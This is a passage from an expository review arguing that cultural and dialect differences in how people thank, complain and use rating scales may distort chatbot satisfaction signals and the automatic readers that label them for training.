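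Thanks may therefore track surprise more closely than quality. Suppose a user thanks a chatbot for 5% of the answers that merely meet expectations, 30% of those that exceed them and none that fall short. The user soon comes to expect good answers from a reliably good assistant, and so thanks it about 5% of the time. An erratic assistant that exceeds expectations a third of the time and falls short otherwise gets thanked 10% of the time, so a developer who counted thanks would prefer it to the reliable one.

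Expectations could also distort comparisons between groups, sometimes by making a chatbot's service to a group look better than it is. People whose language or dialect a chatbot has often misunderstood may be pleasantly surprised by a competent answer, and might thank it more than users who have always had good service. This is a conjecture from research on people, but it gives a reason to doubt that a high rate of thanks proves a group is well served.

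Surprise probably doesn't explain the whole difference between languages. Zinken and colleagues suggest that English and Italian speakers thank more because their cultures place more importance on recognising that the helper chose to help. Two people who are passed the salt could both have expected it, yet only one would feel that the helper's choice deserved thanks.

People also say thanks for practical reasons that have little to do with gratitude. In the recordings deSouza and colleagues studied, people often said "thank you" as they took hold of a dish, which told the other person that it was safe to let go. Earlier researchers found that callers to emergency lines say it when the dispatcher promises to send someone, which moves the call towards its end. A chatbot user's "thanks" may also mean that the conversation is over, as hearts on Meta's chatbot tended to come with goodbyes.

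### What people say they would say

Recordings like these are scarce because transcribing and translating them takes so long. Many researchers instead use a discourse completion task, a questionnaire in which people read a description of a situation and write down what they would say. Everyone responds to the same situation, and researchers can vary the size of the favour or the status of the helper.

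Critics object that people do not necessarily say what they write on a questionnaire. Chalfoun (2025) notes that popular culture treats "please" and "thank you" as both frequent and desirable, and that English-speaking parents drill their children in them. Yet the English speakers that Floyd and colleagues recorded expressed appreciation for about one successful request in seven. A questionnaire would probably have captured the rule that parents teach rather than how often people follow it.

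Defenders reply that the rule is worth knowing because it shows what people consider normal. House and Kádár, in *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics*, argue that researchers need both kinds of data. But the two are not interchangeable as training data, because a chatbot's logs record what users did, while a form that asks "What would you say?" pushes people to say something.

In *On Congratulating, Thanking, and Apologizing in Jordanian Arabic and American English*, Bataineh (2013) asked 50 Jordanians and 50 Americans to respond in writing to nine situations, three of which called for thanks. Some Jordanians wrote no polite formula to a waiter who cleaned up or a brother who turned on a light, but Bataineh cautions that a smile or nod often replaces the formula. Across all nine situations, Jordanians used no formula in 7.1% of their opening remarks, while Americans either used none or ignored the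 other person in 6.7% of theirs.

On those figures, the two groups are almost equally likely to stay silent, but the comparison is weak. Bataineh had trouble finding Americans in Jordan and relied on exchange students, diplomats and embassy contacts, who may have picked up local habits. Twenty of the Jordanians were academics, compared with one of the Americans. The similarity could as easily come from who took part, or from how people answer questionnaires, as from a real likeness between the two cultures.

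Role-plays fall between the two methods, because people speak aloud but know that the situation is invented. Farnia and Abdul Sattar review a 2012 study in which Siebold had 14 Spaniards and 14 Germans act out eight situations that called for thanks. In certain conversations, the Spanish speakers used few thanking formulas and left much of their gratitude implicit, while the Germans thanked explicitly and in many different ways. Like the recordings, the role-plays show that some people convey gratitude without naming it, but with so few speakers they are weak evidence of how common this is in either country.

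### Complaints

Complaining is riskier than thanking, so people have more ways to avoid or soften a complaint. They can say nothing, hint, or ask for a repair without mentioning a fault. They can also blame the other person openly.

Sauer (2000), in *Complaints*, compared 14 speakers of Canadian English with 14 Germans speaking German and 14 Germans speaking English as an advanced second language. Each person responded aloud, on tape, to the same 12 situations, including a snowboarder knocking the speaker over, neighbours playing loud music at night, and a late restaurant order on Valentine's Day. Sauer then classified what each group said in its 168 responses.

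| | Canadians, in English | Germans, in German | Germans, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not state the problem, or only hinted at it | 59.5% | 35.1% | 35.7% |
| Placed no blame on the hearer | 42.2% | 13.7% | 17.9% |
| Criticised the hearer's conduct or character | 1.8% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| Used a threat, as a share of requests to fix the problem | 1.7% | 9.9% | 12.4% |
| Softening words per utterance | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
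| Intensifying words per utterance | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

In Sauer's view, the Canadians were so indirect that hearers might not have recognized over 40% of their responses as complaints. The Canadians were also more likely than the Germans to say they would have kept quiet in real life, in every situation except a statistics course that was too hard. Several Canadians explained that they were not confrontational.

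Germans speaking German blamed people more openly than the Canadians did, but they also used more than twice as many softeners per utterance, contrary to the stereotype of German bluntness. These were often small particles such as *mal* and *ja*, which have no exact English equivalent. The Germans would therefore rank as the gentler complainers by number of softeners but the harsher ones by number of accusations.

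The third group is especially relevant to chatbots because many people write to them in a second language. These Germans had good English and had all spent at least three months in Canada. They still complained about as directly in English as other Germans did in German, although they used fewer softeners and intensifiers. Sorting users by the language they write in would group them with the Canadians, even though the two groups complained differently.

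Sauer's results do not show that equally dissatisfied people complain differently. The Canadians rated the situations as less frustrating than either German group did, so they may have been more restrained partly because they were less annoyed. The groups may also have used the rating scale differently. Each person gave 12 responses, which Sauer's tests of directness treated as independent, so the differences in directness are less certain than the tests suggest.

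How much groups differ also depends on the situation. McConachy and Spencer-Oatey describe an international project from the 1980s in which people completed written dialogues. When asking a roommate to clean up a messy kitchen, about 75% of the Spanish speakers used a direct form such as a command, compared with 10% of the Australian English speakers. When asking someone on their street for a lift home, almost nobody in any group used a direct form.

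The relationship between speaker and listener also affects how people complain, and its effect varies across cultures. *A Contrastive Study of American and Chinese University Students' Complaining Strategies* (2011) used group discussions and questionnaires, and found that American students complained more directly to professors than Chinese students did. Among people of equal status, the Americans complained less forcefully as social distance grew. The Chinese students were forceful with close friends, milder with ordinary friends, and more forceful again with strangers. These results don't support a general claim that one nationality complains more than the other.

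People who keep quiet may complain to somebody else. Linguists distinguish direct complaints, made to whoever is responsible, from indirect ones, made to a third party. A diner who tells the waiter that everything was fine may later warn friends away from the restaurant. Sauer asked participants whether they would speak up, but not whether they would complain to a friend. A company that sees only what users type to its chatbot also misses indirect complaints, so it could mistake a community that complains privately for a contented one.

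### Formulas that mislead

Even when people react, the literal meaning of their words can mislead. Japanese speakers often say *sumimasen*, a common apology, to someone who has done them a favour, to acknowledge the trouble that person took. This habit can carry over into another language. Mariko Kotani's 2002 study examined how Japanese speakers use "I'm sorry" in English conversation to express gratitude. An English reader who did not know the habit might look for a mistake that the speaker regretted.

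Some expressions of thanks contain no word for thanks. A few of Bataineh's Jordanian participants used metaphors, such as "Your light is enough!", said to a brother who had switched on a light. An outsider could mistake this for a comment on the lighting, or even a request to leave the light off.

People can also sound rude while expressing gratitude. In *Peruvian Spanish speakers' cultural preferences in expressing gratitude*, Garcia had people in Lima act out thanking someone they did not know well for a considerable favour. The participants worked to build the relationship, but some of what they said was disrespectful or intruded on the other person's autonomy. Garcia argues that this may be expected and acceptable in that setting. A reader who judged each remark separately could label part of a grateful conversation as hostile.

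Politeness words can also express hostility. Núñez Pertejo (2024) examined cases in which teenagers and adults in London used "please" to confront someone. Tone of voice usually makes the scorn in "Oh, please" obvious, but a reader has only the surrounding words to judge by.

### Dialects of one language

Speakers of the same language can also differ in what they count as ordinary politeness. The best-studied case is "please" in British and American English. *Routine politeness in American and British English requests* (Murphy and De Felice, 2019) compared 675 requests from a collection of British workplace emails with 675 from an American one. Requests were identified by the writer's purpose, so that those without "please" would count too. The British writers used "please" about twice as often.

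The emails came from one British company and one American company, as Murphy explains in *please find attached* (2015), so the difference could partly reflect the two firms. But other researchers have found the same two-to-one ratio elsewhere, so the choice of firms is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

*separated by a common impoliteness marker* reports similar numbers of "please" on British and American websites, but differences in its use that a comparison of total counts would miss. The British "please" is more routine, while the American one may be used more in requests that pose a greater threat to someone's face. "Please fix this" could therefore be unremarkable from a British writer but a sign of some tension from an American one.

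Other national varieties of English differ in how writers handle status. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) cites a comparison of emails that British and Australian undergraduates sent to university staff. The British students showed deference, while the Australians treated their lecturers as social equals and emphasised what they had in common.

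These findings support the idea that dialects have their own politeness norms, but they concern requests, which people can phrase very politely before seeing any answer. They do not show that British speakers thank or complain more than Americans. Floyd and colleagues give a single rate for English, although some of their English data came from an archive in San Francisco.

The studies of "please" also do not cover African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, or the English of India and Singapore. Extending the British-American ratio to these varieties, or using it to guess which speakers thank more, would be a mistake. To adjust for dialect, a developer would need to know how often speakers of each variety thank and complain after answers that satisfied them equally.

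### Differences within a country

Most of the comparisons above use nationality or language to stand for culture. McConachy and Spencer-Oatey point out that this is common in the field and that the link between national culture and ways of speaking remains underdeveloped. Attitudes to hierarchy, for instance, can vary substantially between individuals and situations within one culture. House and Kádár treat region, social class, age, sex and occupation as sources of cultural patterns within a nation.

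Farnia and Abdul Sattar review studies that illustrate these effects. In a Vietnamese questionnaire with 12 situations, students used thanking expressions more often with people they did not know well than with people close to them. In interviews with 20 Jordanian postgraduates, the women seemed to value expressing gratitude more than the men did, while the men were particularly careful to be polite to women they did not know. In another questionnaire, Persian speakers adjusted their thanks more than English speakers did to the size of the favour and the status of the person who did it.

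Status had no significant effect on the recorded thanks in the eight-language study. That does not refute the Persian result, because the people on camera mostly knew each other well and asked for small things, and with only 51 instances of appreciation, the study could have missed any effect that wasn't large. Age also seems to matter, at least for requests, since Elsweiler and colleagues cite research in which German speakers' age affected how directly they asked for things.

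Wide variation between individuals would weaken the first premise. Floyd and colleagues allowed for differences between recordings in their model and found no significant effect, so a few effusive households probably do not account for the high English and Italian rates. But even in those two languages, people stayed silent after about six in seven successful requests, and the same person might thank a stranger for directions and say nothing to a sister who passes the bread.

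## Whether these differences appear in ratings and in talk with chatbots

The evidence on thanking and complaining concerns how people treat each other, but the argument's second premise is that groups also differ in how they express satisfaction with a chatbot. Customer surveys fall between these cases, because respondents rate a service by picking a number on a form, without facing anyone they might offend. If cultural differences did not appear in surveys, they would be less likely to affect how people use a thumbs-up button.

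### Habits with rating scales

These differences also appear in ratings and in talk with chatbots. Many people have a response style, a habit of using rating scales in a certain way whatever the question is about. People with an acquiescent style tend to agree and give positive answers, those with an extreme style favour the ends of the scale, and those with a midpoint style favour the middle.

In *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, Harzing (2022) reviews her studies of these styles, beginning with a 2006 comparison of 26 countries. Respondents in northern and western Europe agreed less readily than those in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Japanese respondents agreed least, disagreed most and chose the midpoint most. Countries in the same region could differ sharply. Russians and Poles often disagreed and seldom chose the midpoint, while Bulgarians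 and Lithuanians seldom disagreed and often chose it. Styles also differed within Malaysia, where respondents of Chinese descent generally fell between Malay respondents and people in China and Hong Kong.

Companies face the same problem when they compare customers across markets. Moss (2018) examined it for the polling company Ipsos in *When Difference Doesn't Mean Different*, and a February 2026 edition adds customer ratings from 2020 to 2025. The 2026 edition ranks 62 markets by the share of customers who rated their satisfaction 9 or 10 out of 10. Uruguay comes first and Belgium third from last. The trade publication CX Dive reports shares of nearly 90% for Uruguay and about 50% for Belgium.

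Some of this 40-point gap may reflect real differences in service. Moss notes that customers' expectations vary with how mature and competitive a market is, and that this is hard to separate from response style. The ratings also come from whatever studies Ipsos ran, so the mix of companies and industries differs between countries. A national habit of generous scoring can't easily explain why Romania ranks second for satisfaction but close to the bottom for willingness to recommend a company.

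Japan came last or nearly last when customers rated companies, when employees rated their pride in their employer, and when the public judged whether the world is changing too fast. These questions have little in common, so a habit in how Japanese respondents answer surveys is a plausible explanation.

Even so, people's answers also depend on the question. Indonesians were the most likely to agree that the world is changing too fast, but among the least likely to agree that the economy favours the rich and powerful. In Ipsos data from 2016, customers in Japan gave lower scores than those in Puerto Rico but distinguished more between industries. The share who gave scores of 8 or more ranged from 27% to 61% across supermarkets, banks and the car industry in Japan, compared with 78% to 83% in Puerto Rico.

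Researchers can remove much of the effect of response style by asking for rankings. A Belgian who rates three banks 7, 6 and 5 and a Uruguayan who rates the same banks 10, 9 and 8 would rank them in the same order. In a 2009 study, Harzing and 26 collaborators found that ranking completely eliminated differences in agreement, extreme answers and midpoint answers. Replacing a five-point scale with a seven-point one reduced extreme and midpoint answers but had very little effect on differences in agreement.

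Moss recommends that companies take a similar approach by comparing a brand with the rivals that the same customers use. The drawback is that a ranking doesn't show how good the services are, since the least bad bank in a country ranks first even if every bank there provides poor service.

### From a ten-point scale to a thumbs button

Choosing between two answers is a form of ranking, so Harzing's result adds evidence that annotators' habits largely cancel out in such comparisons. That evidence doesn't extend to a thumbs-up on a single answer, which is a rating.

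Some survey habits can't appear in thumbs ratings, because the buttons have no midpoint and don't distinguish mild approval from strong. People who would choose 5 out of 10 on a survey must press thumbs-up, thumbs-down or nothing, and many would probably press nothing. An acquiescent style could carry over more directly. Whether a customer gives a 9 depends partly on how good they think a service must be to deserve one, and users make a similar judgment when they decide whether an answer deserves a thumbs-up.

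Surveys ask each respondent for a score, but most chatbot users never press a feedback button, and nobody can tell from satisfaction scores who will. Suppose that Belgians rate 2 of every 100 answers and Uruguayans rate 1, and that 50% of Belgians' ratings and 90% of Uruguayans' ratings are thumbs-up. Belgians would then give 1 thumbs-up per 100 answers and Uruguayans 0.9. A system that counted only thumbs-up would record almost no difference between the countries, while one that used the share of ratings that were thumbs-up would record a gap of 40 percentage points.

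A rating habit measured on one form may also not appear on another. Harzing describes an experiment in which Chinese, Australian and German respondents used the ends of a ten-point scale more when the ends were opposites, such as "Australian" and "Chinese", than when the scale ran from low to high performance. Using a country's customer survey figures to adjust its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would therefore be unsafe.

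### Reactions in chatbot logs

Conversation logs provide more relevant evidence on the second premise. Creo (2024, *An bhfuil Gaeilge agat?*) analysed 781,376 examples in 28 European languages from WildChat and LMSYS, another public collection of chatbot conversations. Topics overlapped heavily across languages, so users of different languages do not seem to want entirely different things.

Creo first used software to score the tone of each conversation's opening message. On a scale from 0 to 1, positive tone averaged 0.25 in French, 0.16 in English and 0.11 in German. Users wrote these messages before receiving an answer, so the scores can't measure satisfaction. They may not reflect manners either, because the chatbots' first replies followed the same order, with 0.31 in French, 0.22 in English and 0.15 in German. The chatbots may have matched their users' tone, or the software may score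 French text as warmer whoever writes it.

Scores for toxic language also varied, averaging 0.006 for users' messages in English, Dutch and German, compared with 0.0007 in Greek and Ukrainian. But these scores do not measure how often people insult the chatbot, because they combine harassment with sexual content, violence and self-harm. A request for a gory story, for example, can raise them.

To measure satisfaction, Creo hand-labelled 1,000 exchanges, each with a request, the answer and the user's next message. A classifier trained on these labels was 82% accurate, and Creo applied it to the logs. The percentages below are calculated from Creo's counts for some of the languages. The last column excludes exchanges the classifier labelled "not applicable".

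| Language | Exchanges | Satisfied, share of all | Satisfied, share of those judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 5,291 | 72% | 75% |
| Portuguese | 11,235 | 71% | 78% |
| Spanish | 7,170 | 70% | 79% |
| French | 4,931 | 69% | 78% |
| German | 5,152 | 64% | 75% |
| English | 194,132 | 63% | 76% |
| Ukrainian | 401 | 58% | 68% |
| Greek | 242 | 45% | 56% |

Creo concludes that speakers of Romance languages, such as Italian and Spanish, were more satisfied and speakers of Eastern European languages less satisfied. The Romance languages' lead depends largely on including unclear exchanges, which the classifier labelled "not applicable". These made up 18% of English exchanges but only 5% of Italian ones. Without them, Italian falls slightly below English, and the other three Romance languages in the table lead English by only two or three points.

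Greek and Ukrainian still score lower, but each score is based on only a few hundred exchanges. Greek speakers may have received worse answers or expressed their satisfaction less openly, or the classifier may have misread them. Creo labelled an average of only 37 exchanges per language, too few to show whether the classifier makes the same errors in each. Creo also did not count thanks or complaints separately, so the results neither confirm nor refute the second premise.

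Language is a rough stand-in for culture. Creo notes that many of the Spanish and Portuguese speakers may be Latin American. The English logs include British, American and Indian users, and people writing in English as a second language.

### What people report about their own manners

Surveys can compare countries directly, although they rely on self-reports. In June and July 2025 the pollster YouGov asked more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries how often they say "please" or "thank you" to AI. Overall, 43% said they regularly do, according to YouGov's own account, published by KTVZ as *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*. Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025) has the full list, which runs from 55.5% in the United Arab Emirates to 31.1% in Denmark.

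The figure was 45.4% in the United Kingdom and 32.3% in the United States, which matches the more frequent British use of "please" in workplace emails. The results for Italy and Poland match the recordings of people at home less well. Italian speakers in the recordings showed appreciation about six times as often as Polish speakers, but YouGov found only a small difference, with 47.4% in Italy and 41.1% in Poland. Italians and Poles may differ less in how they treat machines than in how they treat other people. The difference might also be smaller because YouGov included "please", or because respondents described the manners they approve of rather than what they do.

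Response style could affect these answers too, since "often" is a point on a scale. India, Mexico and the Emirates, which lead YouGov's list, are all in the top third of the Ipsos satisfaction ranking, while Sweden is near the bottom of both. Some of the apparent difference in politeness may therefore come from how people answer surveys.

Differences within countries can be as large as those between them. American women were 14 percentage points more likely than American men to report being polite to AI, a slightly larger gap than the one between Britain and the United States. In Sweden, more men (40%) than women (27%) reported using polite language.

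The wording of the question matters at least as much as the country. According to TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, a December 2024 survey by its publisher, Future, found that 71% of British AI users and 67% of American ones were polite to AI, a gap of 4 points compared with YouGov's 13. Moore (2026) gives a similar British figure in *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*. But when the retailer Moonpig polled 1,500 British adults, only 23% said they thank tools such as ChatGPT, according to IT Brief UK's *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* (2026). The British figures therefore span 48 points, twice the range across YouGov's 17 countries. Moonpig asked only about thanks, however, and its percentage covers all the adults in the poll, including any who don't use AI.

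Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, reported that a third of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* attributes the finding to a survey by the company Searchable.com, which asked about the past year. The company put the rate of derogatory words at 19.1 per 10,000. Nevada had the highest rate of any state, at 22.7.

The two surveys asked different questions, so this result and the 70% of Britons don't show that the British thank chatbots while Americans curse them. The same person may do both. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* describes a survey by the software company Tidio in which users switched between rudeness and kindness, often within one conversation. If people who readily thank a chatbot also readily insult it, a training system would receive more positive and more negative signals from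 them.

### Whether people drop their manners with a machine

The main argument against the second premise is that people may follow different rules with machines, treating a chatbot more like a search box, especially as they get used to it. But many researchers have held that people apply social norms to computers that give social cues, a view known as "Computers Are Social Actors". If they are right, cultural differences should carry over to chatbots at least partly.

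In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 211,414 opening requests from WildChat. They separated the task, any background material and any role given to the chatbot from the remaining wording, such as "Could you please" or "Hi I wanna". They did the same with requests people made to each other on Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The remaining wording made up a much smaller share of the chatbot requests, and its vocabulary was less varied. The difference remained when they excluded bare commands and compared only conversational requests.

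The way people address chatbots also seems to change over time. Zhu and colleagues found that as regular users gained experience, their phrasing changed less and they added more context to their requests. In an experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues with 1,684 people, politeness faded faster with AI than with other people, although a human-like avatar slowed the decline. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), which describes that experiment, also cites a study in which 25 university students were more polite to ChatGPT by voice than in text.

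This is good evidence that people are less polite to machines, but not that cultural differences disappear. Suppose one group thanks people after 14% of favours and another after 2%, and both thank a chatbot half as often. The rates fall to 7% and 1%, but the first group is still seven times as likely to say thanks. The premise would fail only if the groups became more alike, and neither Zhu and colleagues nor Lazebnik and colleagues compared cultures to test that. Zhu and colleagues also studied requests, and someone who drops "please" may still say thanks for a good answer.

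Employers may set their own norms for how staff talk to chatbots. Draft British government guidance advises civil servants not to send chatbots needless messages such as "thank you", partly to save computing power, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Не дякуйте ШІ* ("Don't thank AI", 2026). A civil servant who followed this advice might still thank colleagues, so the lack of thanks to a chatbot would reflect workplace rules rather than British manners or the quality of the answer.

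Public logs also give limited evidence of how most people behave. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the 2,092 long-term users were 11% of all users but sent 28% of the requests. More than 80% of the exchanges that Creo's classifier labelled were in English. A developer with private logs could balance the sample across countries and limit how much each person contributes, but outside researchers have fewer options.

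### How polite requests change the answers

Politeness can also affect how good an answer is, which makes thanks harder to interpret. Mehta and colleagues wrote 500 requests each in English, Hindi and Spanish, with 100 in each of five styles. They sent all the requests to five models, including older versions of GPT, Claude and Llama. Each model answered every request once with no earlier conversation, once after a polite one and once after a rude one, for a total of 22,500 answers. Software gave each answer a score from 0 to 1 that combined eight measures, such as coherence, readability and relevance to the request.

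Averaging the five models' scores gives this pattern:

| Style | How a request might begin | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | "Could you please help me..." | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Deferential | "I am sorry to bother you, but..." | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Challenging | "Seriously? You don't already know..." | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Condescending | "You probably do not even understand..." | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
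| Plain command | "Explain..." | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

On average, deferential prompts scored highest in Hindi, challenging ones in Spanish and plain commands in English. But individual models varied, and in English Claude scored highest with friendly requests and Llama with challenging ones. Mehta and colleagues also report that politeness improved quality by up to 11%, but that figure appears to reflect the tone of the earlier conversation. In English, Llama scored 0.639 after a polite exchange and 0.578 after a rude one, a difference of about 11%.

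The size of these effects is doubtful. None of the eight measures assesses whether an answer is correct. One compares the answer with the wording of the request, so a change of tone could alter the score even if the answer stayed the same. The readability formula was designed for English, which makes comparisons between languages especially unreliable. Still, there is some support elsewhere for the idea that tone affects answers. In simulated cooking conversations, Elsweiler and colleagues found that friendly, talkative requests received longer answers with less information per word.

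If tone does affect the quality of answers, a difference in how often groups thank a chatbot may partly reflect a difference in satisfaction. Suppose two groups ask for the same things in different styles, and one gets a satisfying answer 80% of the time and the other 70%. If both say thanks after 10% of satisfying answers, the first group will thank the chatbot 8 times per 100 answers and the second 7 times, a gap that comes entirely from the answers.

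Comparing two answers to the same request largely avoids this problem, because the tone of the request is the same for both. The American swearing survey is similarly ambiguous. NEWStalk 870 reports that chatbots were less likely to fix a problem when the complaint contained profanity. Swearing may have led to worse replies, or people may have sworn most about the problems that were hardest to fix.

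## How automatic readers of satisfaction misjudge politeness

Users' written reactions usually enter training through an automatic satisfaction reader, which today is often a general-purpose language model given written instructions. The third premise is that this reader fails to correct for differences in politeness and may add to them.

The automatic reader behind *WILDREWARD*, for example, receives the user's previous message, the chatbot's answer and the user's latest message, along with a list of categories and a few sample messages for each. It returns a category number and a brief reason. Peng and colleagues' instructions include a warning that users often ask follow-up questions even when dissatisfied. The instructions do not mention the user's country, dialect or usual way of writing, and every sample message is in English, although the data included Chinese conversations.

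Other methods depend more directly on particular words or emotions. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) treats gratitude in the next message as a sign that the previous answer satisfied the user. For *A benchmark for joint dialogue satisfaction, emotion recognition, and emotion state transition* (2026), a script converted emotion labels into satisfaction labels, and two graduate students then corrected them. With a method like that, misreading someone's emotion can lead to the wrong satisfaction label.

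### Missed and reversed signals

An automatic reader misses a signal when it labels a user's opinion as neutral, and reverses a signal when it records praise as a complaint or a complaint as praise.

The messages below are invented, and the labels are the ones that a reader following mainstream American norms would probably choose.

| Invented message | What the user means | Probable label | Error |
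|---|---|---|---|
| "I wonder if the dates in the table are the newest ones." | The dates are wrong. | Neutral | Missed complaint |
| "I'm sorry, you had to go through that whole list for me." | Thank you for taking the trouble. | Dissatisfied or neutral | Reversed or missed thanks |
| "No. Row 4 is wrong. Fix it, then do March." | This is good work with one slip. | Dissatisfied | Reversed approval |
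| "Nah, you a fool for that last line" | That joke was very funny. | Dissatisfied | Reversed praise |
| "Okay, thank you." | I give up. | Satisfied | Reversed complaint |

The blunt correction is the least clear-cut case, because the user has found a real fault and an automatic reader should detect it. The mistake is to treat the correction as a judgment of the whole answer. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations in which people marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. In one, a Japanese user asked about a drama on terrestrial television, and the chatbot replied that it had found no scheduled reruns. The user wrote back, "No, that's the one currently airing", which looks like a complaint, but the user had not marked the answer as dissatisfying.

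In an example from *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), an assistant says the requested dates are unavailable and offers to check others. The user declines and adds "Thank you." The system classifies the user as satisfied, giving the most weight to the "Thank you". The user may have been happy with how the assistant behaved, but did not get the dates.

### Expression times detection

The rate of approval in a group's records depends on how often its members express satisfaction and on how often the reader notices:

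recorded rate = expression rate × detection rate.

If a group signals satisfaction in 10% of satisfied turns and the reader catches half of those signals, the system records 5%.

Suppose that one group expresses satisfaction in 20% of satisfied turns and another in 10%. A reader that catches half of each group's signals records 10% and 5%, so the ratio stays at two to one. If it catches 80% of the first group's signals but only 40% of the second's, it records 16% and 4%, and the ratio grows to four to one. If the detection rates are swapped, it records 8% for both groups. Equal rates in the logs therefore don't prove that a reader works equally well for everyone.

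Satisfaction that the reader mistakes for complaint needs to be counted separately from satisfaction it misses. In the group whose members express satisfaction in 10 of every 100 satisfied turns, suppose the reader recognizes four of those signals, misses four and labels two as complaints. The data then contains four approvals and two complaints about answers that all pleased the user. The reader can also mistake routine thanks for approval. If the same people say thanks after 5% of the answers that let them down, and the reader counts 80% of those thanks as approval, it records approval for 4% of bad answers. This matches the 4% rate for good answers, so approvals from this group no longer help to tell good answers from bad ones.

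Some measured detection rates are low. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations, then had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in them. The model found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and about 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. On an easier set, in which every message contained feedback, it found 69%. At those rates, a group that reacts in 10% of its turns would have reactions detected in 3.6% or 6.9% of turns. Most of the feedback was negative, so the rates mainly measure how well the model detects complaints rather than thanks. GPT-4o-mini is also old and small, and current models may do better.

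Liu and colleagues compared the model with human annotators, who can also miss hints. Saito and colleagues used a stricter standard, the users' own reports. Their English data has 824 messages, of which 17.8% came right after an answer that dissatisfied the user. They scored how well each method ranked those messages above the rest, on a scale where random guessing gets about 17.8 and a perfect ranking gets 100. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9 when it was given only the user's message. Its score fell to 19.9 when it was also given the answer the user was reacting to, partly because it could misclassify an ordinary change of subject as displeasure.

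These scores depend both on how users express satisfaction and on how well the reader detects it. A dissatisfied user who moves on may leave no sign of dissatisfaction in the text, and no reader could do well on such messages. The result is still a warning to developers, because in practice they have only the text.

### The same cue in four languages

Detection rates will differ between groups if the same words mean different things to them. For *Comparing Styles across Languages* (2023), Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues collected 22,800 excerpts from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles, split equally between English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Native speakers rated each excerpt on a five-point scale from rude to polite. The team then trained a language model to predict the ratings and measured how much each type of word or sentence contributed to its predictions.

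Thanks and apologies indicated politeness in all four languages. "Please" was a strong sign of politeness in Japanese but not in the other three. For example, annotators found the English excerpt "This has been debated to death; please read the archives" quite rude. Familiar forms of address such as "bro" and "mate" tended to indicate rudeness in English and Chinese but politeness in Japanese.

Yes-or-no questions tended to be polite only in English. Chinese annotators rated one such question as slightly rude. It asked whether it was necessary to add so many pictures. If a Chinese user asked a chatbot this, a reader relying on English habits might take it as a request for information and miss the criticism.

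If thanks are polite everywhere, an automatic reader should usually recognise an explicit "thank you" as friendly in any of these languages, and subtler cues pose the greater risk. Politeness also differs from satisfaction, since users can complain politely. Agreement between annotators was low, at 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people who share a language often disagree about what is polite. A developer who wrote rules for each language would still misjudge many individuals.

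### Hostility that isn't there

The best-documented errors linked to dialect come from software that detects offensive language. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was written in African American Language (AAL). The classifiers learned this from the datasets' human labels, which already associated features of the dialect with toxicity.

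Later work found a similar problem in software that recognises emotions. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested several models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of AAL, all the annotators were Black and fluent in the dialect. Among tweets in which annotators saw no anger, the popular model SpanEmo reported anger in 25% of those in General American English (the variety without marked ethnic or regional features) and 60% of those in AAL. Models based on GPT also wrongly reported anger more than twice as often in AAL as in General American English.

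Profanity explains part of this misjudgment. Features of African American Language (AAL) that involve swearing influenced the models and outside annotators more than they influenced annotators who spoke AAL. Dorn and colleagues describe the phrase "You're a fool", which white audiences may hear as an insult but which often signals banter in African American communities. A system that labels anger as dissatisfaction could mistake this phrase for anger and penalize a joke the user was praising.

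This is good evidence that language software can reverse the tone of a message, but it is indirect evidence about satisfaction readers. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and their writers were not addressing a chatbot. Only three annotators spoke AAL. Some speakers may also use less of the dialect when they type to a chatbot, so a satisfaction reader would encounter it less often.

### Whether newer models can read between the lines

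The main reply to the third premise is that current models understand indirect speech far better than older classifiers did. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models in English and Chinese with multiple-choice questions about what a speaker means. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the right meaning of indirect remarks 97% of the time in English and 100% in Chinese. On ironic dialogue from television comedies, it scored 95% in both languages, while native speakers scored 85% in English and 90% in Chinese.

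Large models also tend to soften criticism when people do. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao, 2026) describes an experiment in which models chose what to say about a friend's performance or creative work from phrases such as "was bad" and "wasn't terrible". GPT-4o's choices correlated with people's at 0.75. A model that can choose "wasn't terrible" for poor work might also recognise the phrase as criticism when a user writes it.

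Accuracy depends heavily on which model is used. In *PILAPS*, the smallest version of Llama scored 88% on indirect remarks in English but 37% in Chinese. More than 84% of models' errors on indirect speech or irony came from taking the words literally, the same mistake that leads a model to read a hint as a neutral question. Developers may need to label millions of messages, so they have a financial reason to choose a small model.

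Even large models do less well in some languages. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026), which tests models on indirect remarks in visual contexts, reports that GPT-5.2 was 82% accurate in English and 78% accurate in Korean. As the remarks became more indirect, commercial models made specifically for Korean did better than multilingual ones.

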